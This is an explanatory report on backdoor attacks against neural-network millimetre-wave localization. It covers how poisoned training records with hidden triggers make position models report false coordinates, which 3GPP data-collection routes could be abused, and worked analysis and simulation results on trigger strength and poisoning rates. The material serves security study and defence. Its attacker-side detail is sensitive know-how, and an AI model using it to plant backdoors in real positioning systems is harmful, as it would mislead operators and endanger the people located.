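# Backdoors in deep-learning millimetre-wave localization: hidden triggers, false positions and defences

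## Millimetre-wave localization models and the idea of a backdoor

Millimetre-wave localization estimates a position from radio signals at roughly 30 to 300 GHz, which have wavelengths of 10 millimetres to 1 millimetre. Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, short-range indoor sensors and car radars all use this part of the spectrum. It suits localization for two reasons. Antennas can sit a few millimetres apart, so a small panel holds enough of them to distinguish directions, and the wide channels let a receiver separate signals that arrive very close together in time. Many recent systems use a neural network, called a localization model, for the last step of converting radio measurements to coordinates.

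A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually by adding falsified records to its training data. When a particular pattern, the trigger, is present in the measurement, the model outputs false coordinates. Otherwise it works normally and passes its tests. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, and very little concerns millimetre-wave localization. Zhao, Wang and Mao (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization*, present their simulation study as the first of its kind, and much of the remaining evidence comes from related fields such as radar activity recognition.

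### Locating a device from its channel

In communication-based localization the thing to find is a device with a radio in it, such as a phone or a warehouse robot. The device transmits, and a base station measures what the surroundings did to the signal on its way. That measurement is the channel state information (CSI). Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, define it for Wi-Fi, and the same definition serves for 5G. The device sends a known symbol s_k on the k-th subcarrier, one of the many narrow frequencies that make up the channel. The receiver picks up y_k, and the channel response at that frequency is

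h_k = y_k / s_k

The channel coefficient h_k is a complex number. Its magnitude shows how much the signal faded, and its phase shows how far the wave had turned by the time it arrived. Walls and furniture reflect radio waves, so h_k is the sum of one direct path and several reflected ones, each with its own attenuation and delay, plus noise. Moving the device changes this sum, so engineers can store the channel measured at a place with that place's coordinates and use it as a fingerprint.

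A base station with N_t antennas and N_c subcarriers obtains one such number for every antenna at every subcarrier, which gives a matrix H with N_t rows and N_c columns. Zhao and colleagues turn this matrix into an angle-delay profile (ADP), a grid showing how strongly the signal arrives from each angle at each delay:

A = |V H F|

Here V and F are discrete Fourier transform matrices, of size N_t × N_t and N_c × N_c, and the bars take the absolute value of every entry. A path with a given delay shifts the phase by the same amount from each subcarrier to the next, and a longer delay means a larger shift. A path from a given direction also shifts the phase by a constant amount from antenna to antenna, because the wave reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour. A Fourier matrix separates a signal by how fast its phase changes, so multiplying by F sorts the signal by delay and multiplying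 by V sorts it by angle. This concentrates a path that was spread across the whole of H into a few large entries. Taking the absolute value then discards the phase and leaves a grid of non-negative numbers, 32 by 32 for the indoor scene that Zhao and colleagues use, which a network designed for images can process.

Fingerprinting has an offline phase, in which a surveyor collects measurements at known positions, and an online phase, in which the system estimates where a new measurement came from. A simple system searches the stored fingerprints for the closest match. A neural network does no such search, because training has encoded the survey in its weights. An operator who sees a strange position therefore has no matching record to examine, which makes a false record much harder to trace than in a lookup table.

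### Locating a person or object from its reflections

A radar sensor needs no cooperation from whatever it locates. It sends out a signal and measures the reflections. The common short-range type transmits a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs at a constant slope S. An echo from an object at range R comes back after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. In that time the outgoing tone has climbed by S × 2R/c, so when the sensor mixes the echo with the tone it is currently sending, it gets a steady difference between the two. This is the beat frequency f_b, and solving for the range gives

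R = c × f_b / (2 × S)

If the beat frequency is 2 MHz and the slope is 60 MHz per microsecond, the delay is 2/60 of a microsecond, or about 33 nanoseconds. Light travels 10 metres in that time. This covers the trip out and back, so the object is 5 metres away.

The sensor finds an echo's direction by comparing the signals at several receiving antennas. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, an echo from 30 degrees off straight ahead reaches neighbouring antennas with a phase difference of 90 degrees (180 degrees times the sine of 30 degrees). Range and angle together give the position. At a range of 5 metres, the reflecting object is 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 metres to the side and 5 × cos 30° = 4.33 metres ahead.

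Real scenes contain many reflectors. One Fourier transform over the samples of a chirp separates their beat frequencies, and therefore their ranges; another over the antennas separates their angles. The result is a range-angle heatmap, a radar image showing the reflected strength at each distance and angle. A person doesn't appear in it as a single clean dot, because a body reflects from many points and walls produce ghost images of it. The formula above is therefore not enough, so designers train a network to locate people from the heatmap.

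The ADP and the radar heatmap are both grids of angle against travel time, and this resemblance is the main reason to think that radar results are relevant to channel fingerprints at all. However, the delay in an ADP covers a one-way trip from a transmitter, including any detours, while a radar measures the round trip to a passive object. An attacker has to alter a device's signal or add a transmitter to disturb an ADP, but may only need to carry a highly reflective object to disturb a radar heatmap.

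### Training a position model and scoring it

Training works the same way for both. Each record pairs a measurement x_i with a label l_i, the true coordinates. The network F, with adjustable weights θ, outputs a guess, and the usual training procedure changes the weights step by step to shrink the average squared error over all N records:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖F_θ(x_i) − l_i‖²

This is called regression because the model outputs continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of categories, as a classifier would. The sum has no term for whether a label is true, so a record with false coordinates changes the weights in the same way as a correct one.

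Researchers commonly score the finished model by its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error over a set of test positions. For positions in a plane, this definition is ambiguous. If the model misses by 3 metres in one coordinate and 4 in the other, the straight-line error is 5 metres. Many software routines, however, average over the two coordinates as well as over the positions, which gives √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5 metres. The second figure is always smaller by a factor of √2. Zhao and colleagues report RMSE without a formula, so readers have to infer from the numbers which version they used.

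Squaring also weights large errors heavily. A model that is exact at 99 positions and wrong by 100 metres at one has a straight-line RMSE of 10 metres, the same as a model that is wrong by 10 metres everywhere. Clean and triggered measurements therefore need separate scores, because a single RMSE over both would blur the two behaviours of a backdoored model.

### What a backdoor is, and three things it is not

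Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe a backdoored model as one that has learned both its intended task and a task chosen by the attacker. Their standard example is a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as the administrator. They write mainly about classifiers, but the definition also applies to models that output coordinates. If t is the trigger and l_t is the target position, meaning the false coordinates chosen by the attacker, a backdoored localization model outputs roughly l_i for a clean measurement x_i and roughly l_t for x_i + t.

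The attacker uses poisoned records to teach the model the second task. In the version Zhao and colleagues study, each poisoned record is a genuine measurement with the trigger added and the true label replaced by the target position. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones, so 100 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones give a rate of 0.01.

Three distances describe the outcome of an attack. The clean error is the distance between the reported and true positions without the trigger, and the triggered error is the same distance with it. The attack error is the distance between the output and the target position when the trigger is present, so a low value means that the backdoor works. The last two are easy to confuse. If a device is at (2, 3), in metres, and the target position is (10, 3), a triggered output of (9, 3) gives a triggered error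 of 7 metres and an attack error of 1 metre, which shows that the attacker has steered the model. An output of (2, −4) gives the same triggered error but an attack error of 10.6 metres, because the attacker has disrupted the model without moving its output towards the target. For classifiers, researchers report a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen class.

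A successful backdoor leaves a model's error on clean data about the same, so testing on held-out clean data, the usual check before deployment, cannot reveal it. The older kind of data poisoning, which Gao and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack, aims to make the model worse on everything, so the operator sees the accuracy fall and becomes suspicious.

A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is a measurement that an attacker alters after training to make an untampered model give a wrong output. Xiao and colleagues built such an attack against Wi-Fi localization, which operates below the millimetre-wave band. A malicious device multiplies each of its known symbols by a small calculated weight γ_k before sending it, so the access point measures γ_k × h_k instead of h_k. In live transmissions, the device appeared near a position chosen by the attacker in 71.6%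 of attempts and far from its true position in 99.5%. The attack mostly relied on knowing the model's structure and weights. A backdoor attacker acts earlier, during data collection or training, and can then choose almost any pattern as the trigger.

The line between adversarial perturbations and backdoors is not sharp. Gao and colleagues discuss perturbations that fool a clean model on nearly any input, and they call such a perturbation a "ghost" backdoor. They distinguish it from a trigger because its form depends on the model, while the attacker chooses the form of a trigger, which usually also has a much higher success rate. Both kinds of attack face a limit seen in the Wi-Fi experiment. All antennas at the access point received the same weight for a given subcarrier, so the device could scale whole columns of the channel matrix but could not set single entries. An attacker can easily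 edit one cell of an ADP in a data file but may have no way to transmit the same change.

Jamming and spoofing, the third source of confusion, act on the signal. A jammer drowns it in interference, while a spoofer supplies a false one, such as an echo from an object that does not exist. Both can defeat a positioning system that contains no neural network. This is an old concern in mobile networks. 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, listed devices that fake or alter their location measurements among the key issues in its draft security study *TR 33.814 V0.3.0* (2019). A backdoor attack may well use these techniques, because the trigger has to get into the measurement somehow. In principle, an operator can tell the cases apart by giving the same doctored measurement to a second model trained only on clean data. An adversarial example will often fool that model too, and a convincing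 spoof should, but a backdoor trigger should have little effect on it. Operators rarely have such a model or know for certain that its data were clean.

### Who could insert poisoned records

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Surveying a building means carrying a device from point to point and recording the coordinates at each, so using a public dataset or data from volunteers saves a great deal of labour. However, whoever contributes a record controls both the measurement and the label. Gao and colleagues point out that a victim who trains the model properly on such data still ends up with an infected model. The contributor does not need to know the architecture of the victim's network either, and Zhao and colleagues stress that their attack does not use this knowledge.

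Fingerprints must be collected repeatedly because they become outdated when the surroundings change. *Sidelink Positioning* (2025), an article on positioning over direct links between devices, describes stored fingerprints as ineffective in that setting because a moving device's environment changes so quickly. Fingerprints from a fixed indoor site will stay accurate for longer, but each new survey still gives a dishonest contributor another chance to tamper with the data.

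In federated training, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own measurements and sends only the weight updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. This protects privacy because the measurements never leave their owners, but it also means the server cannot check them for poisoned data. A federated defence therefore has to work on the weight updates.

An outside trainer has more power than any contributor. Gao and colleagues describe customers who lack the skill or the computers to train a network, so they give their data and chosen design to a company that trains it for them. That company can add whatever records it likes. Zhao and colleagues note that an intruder in the cloud service could also tamper with the training steps themselves.

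Suppliers of pretrained models come last in the chain. Developers often download such a model and adapt it to their own site with a small local dataset. An attacker can take a popular clean model, train it further on poisoned records and publish the result. The developer's own data may then be clean, and the poisoned records are not available to inspect. Gao and colleagues also list corrupted training software and tampering after deployment, neither of which requires poisoned records.

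Gao and colleagues based their list largely on image and text research. Zhao and colleagues name public datasets, pretrained models and cloud platforms as risks for localization too, but they tested only poisoned data.

### Positioning models in the mobile standards

How easily an attacker could use these routes in a mobile network depends on who collects the training data, which standards have begun to settle. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which issues its specifications in numbered releases, studied machine learning on the radio link in Release 18, with positioning as one of the main use cases, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025). Release 19 turned part of that study into specifications, which cover 5G in general, including both its lower bands and millimetre wave.

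The survey *AI-driven Wireless Positioning* (2025) separates direct positioning, where the model outputs the location, from assisted positioning, where the model supports a conventional calculation. 3GPP Release 19 contains both. *Introduction of AIML Positioning*, a 3GPP working-group change request dated 1 September 2025, sets out three arrangements. The location server in the table is 3GPP's location management function, the part of the core network that manages positioning.

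| Case | Where the model runs | What it outputs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device | The device's position | The server may send the device reference measurements with known positions |
| 3a | The base station | A measurement, such as a signal's arrival time | The base station may train the model, with labels from the location server |
| 3b | The location server | The device's position | The location server may train the model |

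Cases 1 and 3b fit the definition of a localization model. The model in case 3a fits it only indirectly, because its labels are times rather than positions. An attacker poisoning it would falsify an arrival time, and an error of 33 nanoseconds corresponds to 10 metres of path. The effect on the final position would depend on the measurements from the other base stations.

In the change request's procedure for collecting labels in case 3a, a base station requests training data by adding a note to its ordinary measurement response. The server replies with a report containing the true value, a time stamp and an indication of the label's quality. For case 3b, draft text in 3GPP's *Clarification on data collection for LMF based AIML positioning* has the server gather measurements from devices and base stations, together with the true positions. Alternatively, the server may request a finished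 model from the network's analytics function, which amounts to the pretrained-model route inside an operator's own network. These procedures are specific to positioning. In 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, the general scheme for network-side data collection applies only to beam management, and the device-side scheme covers beam management and channel prediction.

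The measurement and its label often come from different equipment. In one 3GPP working-group discussion, companies proposed matching the two by time stamp. An attacker could then falsify the time stamp as well as the measurement or the label, since a wrong time stamp would attach a genuine measurement to the wrong label.

One source of the labels is the positioning reference unit, a device at a known location that measures signals and reports them. In 3GPP's *Summary #2* (2025), a record of a November 2025 meeting, Nokia calls these units "the most reliable entity to generate dataset points". This is one company's view, and it is plausible if the only concern is honest error, but a unit could also be hostile. According to the change request, a reference unit is to the server simply a device with a known location, so anyone who controlled one, or could alter its recorded location, would be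 supplying the records that everyone else trusts most.

By that November meeting, the Release 19 positioning work had reached maintenance, the stage of corrections. The European standards body ETSI has since published Release 19 editions of the protocols that carry the data. *NR Positioning Protocol A (NRPPa)* (2026), used between base station and server, was published in February, and *LTE Positioning Protocol (LPP)* (2026), used between device and server, in April. ETSI published an edition of the wider location-services specification, *5G System (5GS) Location Services (LCS)* (2026), in July. Release 20 is under way, and *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) describes it as having a 5G part with both studies and binding specifications and a 6G part with studies only.

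A draft contribution to 3GPP's Release 19 security study raised concerns about authorizing whoever retrieves these models and about the privacy of the collected data. A further 3GPP study, *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), was still a draft in late 2025. Authorization would keep unauthorized parties from fetching or replacing a model, but it would not stop a reference unit with valid credentials from reporting a false position.

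## Analysis: how poisoned records teach a position model a second rule

What a model learns from poisoned records depends mostly on whether it can distinguish measurements with the trigger from those without it. The arithmetic below holds for any model trained on squared error, so it applies directly to millimetre-wave localization. The published theory and experiments cover linear models, image tasks and tabular data, but not radio measurements.

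### One output or two

Take a corridor 10 metres long, so that a position is a single number, and suppose that a survey has collected many near-identical measurements at one point in it. If the network cannot distinguish the poisoned measurements from the clean ones, it has to give them all the same output o. For every clean record with true position l there are p poisoned records with target position t, where p is the poisoning rate, so the loss is proportional to

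(o − l)² + p × (o − t)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output:

o = (l + p × t) / (1 + p)

With 1,000 clean records at 4 metres and 10 poisoned ones labelled 9 metres, p is 0.01 and the output is 4.09/1.01, or 4.05 metres. The attack fails because the model gives this same output for clean and triggered measurements, which is only 5 centimetres from the true position but almost 5 metres from the attacker's target. To move the shared output halfway to 9 metres, the attacker would need as many poisoned records as clean ones.

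If the network can distinguish clean and triggered measurements, the loss splits into two sums that can be minimised independently. The network can bring both to zero by outputting 4 metres for the clean measurements and 9 metres for the triggered ones, so the error on clean measurements need not rise.

Most real cases fall between these two. Let c(x) be how common a measurement x is among clean records and b(x) how common it is among poisoned ones. A network flexible enough to treat every measurement separately, with unlimited data, would output

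o(x) = (c(x) × l + p × b(x) × t) / (c(x) + p × b(x))

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted average in its proofs, with labels of 0 and 1 in place of coordinates. The output is halfway between the clean and poisoned labels when b(x)/c(x) equals 1/p. At a poisoning rate of 0.01, this happens when the measurement is 100 times as common among poisoned records as among clean ones. If it is 1,000 times as common, a clean label of 4 metres and a poisoned label of 9 metres give an output of (4 + 10 × 9)/11, or about 8.5 metres.

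Some developers train on absolute error, for which the best single output is the median. The median of a thousand 4s and ten 9s is exactly 4, so a minority of poisoned records doesn't shift the best output when the network can't recognise the trigger. As the trigger becomes more recognisable, the best output stays at the true position until poisoned records make up half of the records the network can't tell apart, then jumps to the target. With squared error, it would move gradually.

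### Why a fixed false position needs a nonlinear network

A model can recognise the trigger and still fail to send every device to the same place. Suppose it can only add a constant to its position estimate when the trigger is present. If true positions are spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres and the target is 9 metres, the best constant is the average difference between target and true position, which is 9 − 5 = 4 metres. A device at 2 metres then appears at 6 metres, and one at 8 metres appears at 12, beyond the end of the corridor. The attack error averages 2.5 metres, and more poisoned records will not reduce it, because 4 metres is already the best constant.

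A fixed target needs a correction of 7 metres for a device at 2 metres and only 1 metre for a device at 8. The trigger must therefore change how the model uses the rest of the measurement. A common building block of neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), makes this easy, since it replaces any negative number with zero. Let s be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let l be the position that the network would normally report. The function

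max(0, l − 10 × s) + 9 × s

returns l for a clean measurement. With the trigger present, the first part is zero for every position in the corridor, so the output is always 9. Real networks spread such switching over many units, but a single one is enough to show the principle.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit from the attacker's side in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They prove that an attacker can force a linear regression model to one fixed output, but only by rescaling the trigger for each input according to the model's normal prediction. Suppose the attacker wants every device in the corridor to appear at 9 metres, using a trigger that adds 4 metres at normal strength. A device at 2 metres would need 1.75 times that strength, and a device at 8 metres would need a quarter of it. The attacker would therefore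 have to know roughly where the victim is. For ReLU networks, the paper proves only that the trigger pushes the output above zero, which is enough to decide a two-way classification but not to set a coordinate.

### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

In their localization attack, Zhao and colleagues aim for a fixed false position. Other goals are possible, and each needs its own score. The table uses the same corridor and a device whose true position is 2 metres.

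| Goal | Label on a poisoned record | Successful output | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 9 m, wherever the device was | 9 m | Distance from the output to 9 m |
| Constant displacement | True position plus 4 m | 6 m | Distance from the output to the displaced position |
| Scaled value | Half the true position | 1 m | Ratio of the output to the true value |
| Untargeted error | Any false position | Anything far from 2 m | Triggered error, compared with a clean model's |

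An output of 6 metres fails the first goal and fully achieves the second, although the triggered error is 4 metres in both cases. Constant displacement is also the only targeted goal in the table that a purely additive model can learn. *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, explains that constant displacement's counterpart in classification is the "all-to-all" attack, which relabels every digit i as i + 1. Scaling makes most sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as a count or a distance from a base station, because the result of scaling a coordinate depends on where the map's origin lies.

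If an untargeted attack gives each poisoned record a random position, a regression model trained with squared error does best by reporting the average of those positions whenever it recognises the trigger. If the positions are spread evenly along the corridor, the model learns to report the midpoint, 5 metres, every time. The attack then works as a fixed-position attack rather than causing the random errors the attacker may have wanted.

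In classification, a backdoor attack succeeds when the model outputs the attacker's chosen class. A position model will almost never output exactly the attacker's target, such as 9 metres, so measuring the attack success rate requires choosing how close an output must be to count. Gulyás, whose model estimates the three angles of a person's head, counts a success when all three are within 10 degrees of facing straight ahead. About 27% of the images already show such a pose, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 27%. She therefore adds a stricter measure that counts only images whose predicted pose is outside this range before the trigger is added and inside it afterwards.

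The same problem would arise indoors. In a 10-by-10-metre room, a circle of radius 3 metres around a central target covers 28% of the floor, while a circle of radius 1 metre covers 3%. A localization attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the tolerance and the rate that a clean model gets on the same triggered measurements.

### What makes a trigger learnable

The weighted average above also shows how strong a trigger needs to be. If the trigger raises one cell of an ADP by s, and the cell's natural values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a measurement at the raised level is exp(s²/2σ²) times as common among poisoned records as among clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01, this ratio must reach 100 to move the output halfway, which requires a trigger of about 3σ. At a rate of 0.001, the trigger only needs to be 3.7σ. If the trigger changes nine cells that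 vary independently, about 1σ in each is enough at a rate of 0.01.

A consistent trigger is easier to learn because every poisoned record contains the same pattern. If the trigger appears at random in one of ten cells, the network has only a tenth as many examples of each version to learn from, and the ratio for any one version has to be 1,000 instead of 100. This overstates the difficulty for networks that can recognise a pattern wherever it appears, but a transmitted trigger will also vary in strength and shape.

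Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into bounds. In their model, an attacker picks a share ρ of the training records, adds the same trigger to each and relabels them all as class 0. The learner estimates the probability of class 1, so the theory covers regression only in the sense of predicting a number between 0 and 1. It assumes that natural measurements become steadily rarer away from each class's average, and that the trigger is large compared with the gap between the two classes along its direction. For squared error, their upper bounds simplify to

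clean risk ≤ (R + C × h) / (1 − ρ)

triggered risk ≤ (R + C × h) / ρ

Risk here is the expected loss relative to the best possible prediction. R is this risk on the poisoned mixture, C is a constant, and h is the chance that a natural measurement differs from its class average by at least a quarter of the trigger's size in the trigger's direction. With 1% of the records poisoned, the first denominator is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. A small poisoned share therefore barely weakens the guarantee on clean data but makes the guarantee on triggered data about a hundred times weaker. These are upper limits, so the risks in an actual attack may be much lower.

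For measurements that follow a bell curve in every direction, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given size lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. The trigger's size must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of records, because more data reduce the model's ordinary error, and the overlap between clean and triggered data must shrink with that error. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size works. Peinemann and colleagues point out that "works" means only that the error stays within some constant factor of a clean model's error, and the constant could be large. The theory also assumes that the poisoned share stays fixed as the dataset grows, and does not cover a share that shrinks towards zero.

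In an ADP, the cells that vary least are likely to be those for angles and delays at which no signal arrives. A simulation without noise may leave these cells almost constant, so even a faint trigger would stand out. A real receiver adds noise to every cell, which raises the minimum trigger size. This inference from the theory is a reason to expect triggers to look easier to plant in simulated localization data than they are in hardware.

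### Strength can replace numbers, up to a point

Linear regression permits a more exact account. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, assume bell-curve inputs with a standard deviation of 1, labels of −1 and +1, and a small penalty on large weights. They find that the trigger's average pull on the output is proportional to

α² × θ / (1 + α² × θ)

where α is the trigger's strength in standard deviations and θ is the poisoned share of the data. At a share of 1%, the pull reaches half its maximum at a strength of 10. This is far more than the 3σ calculated for a fully flexible model, because a linear model has to give the trigger cell one weight for all inputs. That weight multiplies the cell's natural variation too, so a large one would spoil the clean predictions. A nonlinear network can ignore the cell until its value becomes unusual.

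In this formula, an attacker who halves the trigger's strength needs four times as many poisoned records, and one who can use a very strong trigger needs hardly any. A single record among 2,000 would have half the maximum pull at a strength of about 45. Peinemann and colleagues prove that one record can be enough, and confirm it on two regression datasets of about 2,000 records each, one for predicting motor impairment from voice measurements and the other for predicting the age of shellfish from their dimensions. The attacker has to know the training method and the range of the data. The strength at which the proof guarantees success can put the record far outside the range of ordinary data, although a record inside that range worked for the voice data. They do not test whether data screening would catch the poisoned record.

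Their analysis of clean error explicitly covers regression. If k of the n training records are poisoned, the expected clean risk is at most 1/(1 − k/n) times the model's risk on the poisoned mixture. For 10 poisoned records in 1,010, that factor is 1.01. If the trigger uses a direction in which clean data are always zero, the best poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as the best clean one. Both results assume that each poisoned record contains only the trigger. The localization attack adds the trigger to a genuine measurement, so the proofs do not strictly apply to it.

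An attacker can make the trigger in a data file stronger than any they can later produce on site. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch for two-class problems in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They prove that, with the test trigger held fixed, attack success rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, while clean accuracy keeps rising. They observed the same pattern in ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 5% of its training data poisoned.

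The corridor gives the same shape. Let a linear model try to learn the 4-metre offset from a training trigger of strength α, and let the attacker later manage a strength of only a. The offset that the model then produces is roughly

4 × p × α × a / (1 + p × α²)

With p = 0.01 and a = 5, a training trigger of strength 5 gives an offset of 0.8 metres and one of strength 10 gives 1 metre, but one of strength 40 gives only 0.47 metres. A model trained on a very strong trigger can fit its poisoned records with a small weight, and a weak trigger multiplied by that weight produces only a small offset. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger triggers work better, because they use the same trigger in training and testing.

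### Tests on crowd counts and head angles

Crowd counting was an early test of the squared-error argument. The model takes a photograph and outputs a density map, whose values add up to the number of people. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) blended a rain pattern into some of the training images and deleted most of the head annotations for those images, so that the model would output 20% of the true count whenever the pattern appeared.

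Sun and colleagues give the poisoned images as a share of the whole training set. At a share of 5%, a model that could not detect the rain would predict 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 96% of the true count, for every image. CSRNet, a widely used model, predicted 101% on clean images and 33% on rainy ones. With 10% poisoned, it predicted 98% and 24%. A model trained on rainy images with correct labels predicted 105% on them, so the rain itself did not cause the low counts. The network had learned two rules, although the second was incomplete at the lowest poisoning rate.

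The results were less consistent for SFANet, another of the five models. Its figure on rainy images was 44% with 5% of the training set poisoned, 59% with 10% and 34% with 20%. The clean figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because overcounts and undercounts can cancel in an average ratio.

In this study, a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels left the density maps almost unchanged even when 20% of the images were poisoned, and triggers that covered the whole image worked best. Sun and colleagues explain that a small patch affects only the nearby part of the map. But a position model condenses the whole measurement into two or three coordinates, so a trigger in one cell can influence every coordinate. Their advice to use large triggers may therefore not apply to localization.

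In the head-pose thesis, Gulyás tested the harder goal of one fixed output. She added a brightness gradient to between 5% and 50% of the training images and relabelled them as facing straight ahead, with all three angles zero. With 5% poisoned, the outputs for 99.95% of triggered images fell within the 10-degree tolerance, and at higher shares all of them did. Her other figures suggest that the outputs were much closer to the target than 10 degrees. At each share, the error on the partly poisoned validation set almost exactly equals the clean error multiplied by the share of images left clean. With half the images poisoned, for instance, it is 3.15 degrees, against a clean error of 6.30. If she poisoned the same share of the validation images as of the training images, the triggered ones added almost nothing to the error, so their outputs must have been almost exactly on target. A constant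 offset could not produce the same output for every triggered image, because the heads face many different ways.

The triggered outputs show that the network learned two rules, but her results on clean error are weaker evidence. The backdoored models had clean errors of about 6 degrees, compared with 2.74 for the clean model, but these figures are not comparable because she tested the clean model on a random split of the images and the others on separate folders. The clean error stayed roughly level as the poisoned share grew, but this could happen even if the network ignored the trigger, because she trained on absolute error, for which a minority of false labels need not move the output.

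Gulyás also tried leaving every label correct and adding the gradient only to images that already faced forward. This worked less well, as expected from the loss, because the network can fit such records with the ordinary rule and does not need to learn another. With every forward-facing image poisoned, a gradient of strength 70 in both training and testing succeeded 54% of the time. Training at strength 20 and testing at 70 raised this to 87%, while training at 70 and testing at 20 gave 28%, about what an accurate clean model would score. These results agree with the prediction by Flynn and colleagues that an overly strong training trigger weakens the attack, although their proofs do not cover this regression task.

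## Simulation experiments on channel fingerprints

The direct evidence that a millimetre-wave localization model can learn a backdoor comes from one set of simulations, which Zhao and colleagues presented at IEEE GLOBECOM in December 2023. They used the same method to attack models in two simulated scenes, one indoors at 60 GHz and a much larger one outdoors at 3.5 GHz. Only the indoor scene is millimetre wave, so the outdoor results are supporting evidence.

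### The two scenes

Both scenes come from *DeepMIMO* (Alkhateeb, 2019), a public generator of radio channel data. It builds the channels by ray tracing, in which software follows the paths a radio wave would take through a modelled room or street and calculates what arrives at the receiver. The scene and a list of parameters fully determine the data, so anyone can regenerate the same channels.

Two members of the backdoor team had used these scenes before, in *Robust Massive MIMO Localization Using Neural ODE in Adversarial Environments* (Boora, Wang and Mao, 2022), which gives the radio settings. The indoor scene is a 10 by 11 metre conference room and its hallways, where one base station has 32 antennas and uses 32 subcarriers over 500 MHz. In the outdoor scene, one base station with 64 antennas stands where two streets cross and uses 64 subcarriers over 10 MHz. If the backdoor study kept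 these bandwidths, one delay cell of an ADP covers 0.6 metres of path indoors and 30 metres outdoors (the speed of light divided by the bandwidth).

The indoor survey covers about 6% of the room's floor, a strip of 1.2 by 5.49 metres with coordinates from (26.34, 6.18) to (27.54, 11.67). The outdoor area measures 36 by 219.8 metres and contains 199,100 positions, spaced 20 centimetres apart in 1,100 rows of 181. NVIDIA's *Using the DeepMIMO Dataset with Sionna*, a tutorial for a radio simulator, also gives 181 positions per row. The tutorial uses a 60 GHz version of the same streets, so someone could repeat the outdoor experiment at millimetre wave.

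The indoor positions are even denser. Boora and colleagues had 66,483 records from 550 rows, close to the 66,550 that a grid with 1-centimetre spacing would hold. A surveyor would not measure a room that finely. At a poisoning rate of 0.01, a dataset of this size contains about 660 poisoned records, while a survey of 1,000 points would contain only 10, leaving the network far fewer examples from which to learn the trigger. The simulation therefore probably makes the attack look easier than it would be after an ordinary survey.

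### The models and the triggers

Zhao and colleagues used convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. The indoor network had five convolutional layers for its 32 by 32 ADPs, and the outdoor network had six for its 64 by 64 ADPs. In each network, three ordinary layers then turned the result into two coordinates. Both networks trained for ten epochs, or passes through their training data. Every poisoned record carried the false label (0, 0) indoors or (200, 200) outdoors.

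The first trigger adds a fixed value to one corner cell of the ADP. Natural cell values indoors range from 0.0001 to 0.0162. With trigger values above 0.0005, the triggered error was about 20 metres. With a trigger value of 0.0001, the attack failed at poisoning rates of 0.005 and 0.01, but at a rate of 0.1 the triggered error was 18.6 metres.

In that last result, the network did recognise the trigger, a change no larger than the smallest value in the grid. If it had missed the trigger entirely, the triggered error would have been about 2 metres according to the squared-error formula, even with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. By the same formula, a trigger this recognisable should have moved the output slightly more than halfway to the target at a rate of 0.01, but it had almost no effect. Ten epochs may have been too few for the network to learn from so few examples.

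Outdoors, where natural values run from 0.0003 to 0.457, the pattern was similar. A trigger of 0.005 worked at rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but not at a rate of 0.005. A trigger of 0.001 worked only at a rate of 0.1, and then only partly. Zhao and colleagues recommend an outdoor trigger of 0.0005 at a rate of 0.01 or 0.1, but that trigger is smaller than any they tested outdoors. They probably meant 0.005, which worked at exactly those two rates.

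The second trigger covers the whole ADP. The attacker creates a fixed pattern by drawing a random number for each cell from a normal distribution and taking its absolute value, then adds this pattern to every poisoned record. All the noise experiments used a poisoning rate of 0.01. In the table, trigger size is the square root of the sum of the squared cell values, calculated from the settings. The errors are the published values, in metres.

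| Scene | Mean | Standard deviation | Trigger size (calculated) | Triggered error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | 19.98 | 0.41 |
| Indoor | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0032 | 19.13 | 0.83 |
| Indoor | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 19.74 | 6.98 |
| Indoor | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00045 | 19.67 | 19.67 |
| Outdoor | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | 164.22 | 17.55 |
| Outdoor | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0064 | 169.20 | 20.18 |
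| Outdoor | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 162.57 | 6.16 |
| Outdoor | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00091 | 15.21 | 23.07 |

### What the large errors measure

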